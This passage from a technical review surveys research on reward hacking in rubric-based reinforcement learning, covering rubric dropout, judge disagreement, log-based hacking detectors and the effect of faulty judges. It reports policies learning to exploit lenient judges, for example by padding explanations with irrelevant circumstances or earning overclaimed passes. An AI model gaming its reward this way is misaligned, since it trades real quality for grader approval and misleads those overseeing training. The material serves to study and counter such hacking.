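In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak judges, the gap was closest to zero in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training judge's own reward peaked at or near the end. The panel's scores for the rubric-conditioned answers stayed stable, which suggests that the gap did not narrow because those answers got worse.

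The benefit of stopping at the right time was small. Across three policy sizes with the weak medical judge, the checkpoint with the best gap had at most 0.13 per cent less panel reward than the ideal checkpoint, while the one with the highest training reward had between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent less.

The gap also can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even in the medical run where judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

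### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, compare just two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplies the training reward, and every 20 steps both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, mark responses to questions from a different benchmark. Yang and colleagues track four quantities:

- the stronger judge's score
- the difference between the two judges' scores
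- the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that only the training judge passes
- the full-rubric reward on the training questions, to check that a remedy doesn't simply slow learning

The test is whether the two judges' scores move in opposite directions. A judge that is always 10 points too generous shifts its own curve by a constant and can't make the other judge's curve fall. A stronger judge could still make the result misleading if its errors change as the policy changes.

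Without any remedy, Qwen3-8B's score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the score given by the training judge rose to 72 per cent. At step 600, the training judge passed 87.7 per cent of the positive criteria. The stronger judge rejected nearly half of these passes, but it passed criteria that the training judge had failed in only 2.5 per cent of all cases.

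The remedy is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. All responses to a prompt face the same selection, so they remain comparable. If $f$ is the probability of leaving out a criterion, and we ignore the minimum of three and any rescaling, the advantage of response $i$ has

$$\text{mean }(1-f)A_i,\qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_jA_{ij}^2$$

For $y_3$ in the four-response example, with credits of +0.25, +0.15 and −0.10, dropout with $f=0.5$ gives the total credit a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If a response earned the same +0.30 from thirty criteria worth +0.01 each, the standard deviation would be 0.03. Dropout therefore makes training noisier for responses that rely on one or two criteria, which may slow the learning of a trick that satisfies a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this argument only as intuition,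 and the noise would equally slow the learning of a genuine improvement on that criterion.

The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

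For the 8B policy, 50 per cent dropout also reduced the overclaim fraction from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent in medicine and from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent in science. It hardly changed each run's best score, so its main effect is to slow the later decline. A developer who could stop at the peak would score 31.2 per cent in medicine without dropout, more than the late-training average of 30.1 per cent with dropout.

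The smaller gains are uncertain because nearly every setting was run only once. The exception was the 4B policy in medicine with 50 per cent dropout, which averaged 26.2 in the first run but 23.1 in the second, where the 3-point gain in the table disappeared.

Rubrics often state one requirement in several ways, so when dropout removes a criterion, a near-copy can keep rewarding the same behaviour. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops whole groups. At a 50 per cent dropout rate, it removes both copies of a duplicated criterion half the time, while independent dropout does so a quarter of the time. Block Dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the six published comparisons. The 2.8-point difference was in the 4B medical setting, where independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

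POW3R gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary across responses. In medicine, it averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the run without dropout, and had a higher overclaim fraction. This may be because wrong verdicts also create variation. If all the responses fail a criterion but the judge wrongly passes one of them, the criterion looks informative and gains weight.

### Detecting hacking from training logs

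In ordinary runs, it is hard to tell when reward hacking begins because the judge's biases are unknown. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds a known bias to the reward so that it can track the biased and unbiased scores separately. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature the bias favoured was already more common in good responses, because ordinary training then reinforced that feature too.

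They then tested whether a detector could find the step at which hacking began from the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores alone. Two monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases, and seeing the scores didn't help. An agent that compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis and tested it with measurements across steps found all six, with an average error of 20 steps. General coding agents also found all six but were less precise about the timing. A single response may look normal even when the change over hundreds of steps is obvious. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

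### Which errors do harm

All these studies use one model to check another. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a program can calculate the correct reward exactly. The policy being trained explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. There are 124,416 possible combinations of circumstances, few enough for the program to work out which circumstances mattered to each decision. The exact reward is high if the explanation cites the circumstances that mattered and no others.

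They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with this reward and with deliberately faulty versions of it. Selection error is the probability that a faulty judge prefers the worse of two explanations, measured before training. The policy started with a true score of 0.731, and two scores mean two runs:

| Fault in the judge | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
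| Rewards any sufficient set of reasons, however padded | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores irrelevant reasons | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of circumstances at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Can't distinguish some similar circumstances | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Doesn't know one of the rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |

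The first two faults let the policy gain reward by padding, and it learned to cite about eight circumstances in cases where three mattered. Checking only the decision gave every response the same reward in 137 of the 150 steps, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from.

A judge that didn't know one of the rules gave scores that were much too low, but this did little harm because GRPO normalizes scores within each group. If a judge reports $\tilde R_i=aR_i+b$ with $a>0$, subtracting the group's mean removes $b$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$, so the advantages are exactly right. Other errors that keep the responses in the correct order change the size of the advantages, but the best response still gets the largest advantage. A language model that read the explanations in place of the program had a selection error of 0.09 on the training rules. It also did no measurable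 harm, and the final score was 0.865.

For the same selection error, judges that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too severely. Generous judges still did more damage when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and hardware, but the amount of damage changed. The damage from the first padding fault was 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later ones. They couldn't explain this difference. The results come from a single, highly structured task and models of about 4 billion parameters.

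### What a wrong verdict does to token-level credit

These experiments give every token of a response the same advantage. Methods that localise credit haven't been trained with a controlled amount of judge error, so the effect of judge error on them has to be inferred.

Independent errors partly cancel in a weighted sum, as Bhattarai and colleagues showed. With an error variance of $\tau^2$ per verdict and normalised weights $\alpha_j=s_j/S$, the variance under uniform broadcast is $\tau^2\sum_j\alpha_j^2$ at every token. With relevance weights $w_{ijt}$, the variance at token $t$ becomes

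$$\tau^2\sum_j\alpha_j^2w_{ijt}^2$$

For weights of 5, 3 and 2, the first expression is $0.38\tau^2$. If four tokens out of ten receive all the credit for criterion 1, their relevance weight is 2.5 and their error variance is $1.56\tau^2$, about four times as large.

Localising also enlarges the correct credit by the same factor, so it matters more how often a token is pushed in the wrong direction. Suppose three active criteria have equal weight, half the group meets each one, and the judge gets 10 per cent of verdicts wrong at random. If the criteria are independent, uniform broadcast pushes the tokens for a given criterion the wrong way 30 per cent of the time (25 per cent even with a perfect judge), while perfectly localised credit does so 10 per cent of the time. But if a response always meets all three criteria or none, the three verdicts are on the same thing and uniform broadcast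 follows the majority, so it is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Localised credit is still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

Averaging therefore protects a token only if the other verdicts carry information about the criterion that applies to that token. Real rubrics fall between the two extremes, because responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on others.

In the earlier example of $y_3$, the judge missed one pass, which reversed the localised credit for a correct passage but left the overall advantage positive. A false pass can instead reinforce a passage that failed.

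False passes may also receive a disproportionate share of localised credit. If all eight responses truly fail a criterion, the criterion should be inactive. But at the error rates in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, and assuming independent errors, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly pass at least one of the eight about 69 per cent of the time, and gpt-oss-120b about 41 per cent. If only one response passes, it earns a credit of $\tfrac78\alpha_j$, compared with $\tfrac12\alpha_j$ when half the group passes. CoCA redistributes only the largest credits in each response, so it would tend to select such an error. Because the response doesn't contain the required content, none of its tokens should receive that positive credit.

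Penalties for failed criteria may be safer to localise than rewards for passed ones, at least late in training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge accepted about a fifth of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had failed, but rejected nearly half of those it had passed. In science, the stronger judge accepted only about 1 per cent of the failed criteria.

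Xie and colleagues measured how often SRaR's judge gives the wrong verdict and how often it picks the wrong step. If these errors were independent, the judge would get both the verdict and the step right only about 72 per cent of the time.

A judge's real errors may not be independent. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* deliberately corrupts verdicts and measures how closely the resulting advantages match the correct ones. Its correction for judge noise came closer than the plain criterion score in all 19 comparisons when random errors affected 30 per cent of the criteria, but did worse in all 19 when the judge was instead more lenient towards longer responses. The test covered advantages for whole responses and didn't include training a policy with token-level credit.

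The closest evidence from training is SRaR's small loss in mathematics with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. That judge wrongly passed more than a third of medical criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, but its verdicts may be much better in mathematics. No baseline with uniform credit used the same judge. A direct test would corrupt a known share of verdicts during training and compare uniform with localised credit, once with random errors and once with errors that favour long responses.

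Some designs limit in advance how much damage a wrong verdict can do. DRACO's weights can't reverse the sign of an advantage, although Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently wrong judge can still do harm. Another option would be to localise credit only when several judges agree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) already uses a group of judges as the training reward and takes their disagreement into account, though not for individual tokens. Disagreement does seem to identify doubtful verdicts. In FinResearchBench II, human experts were also divided on 60 per cent of the items that split the three judges. But requiring agreement wouldn't filter out errors that all the judges share.
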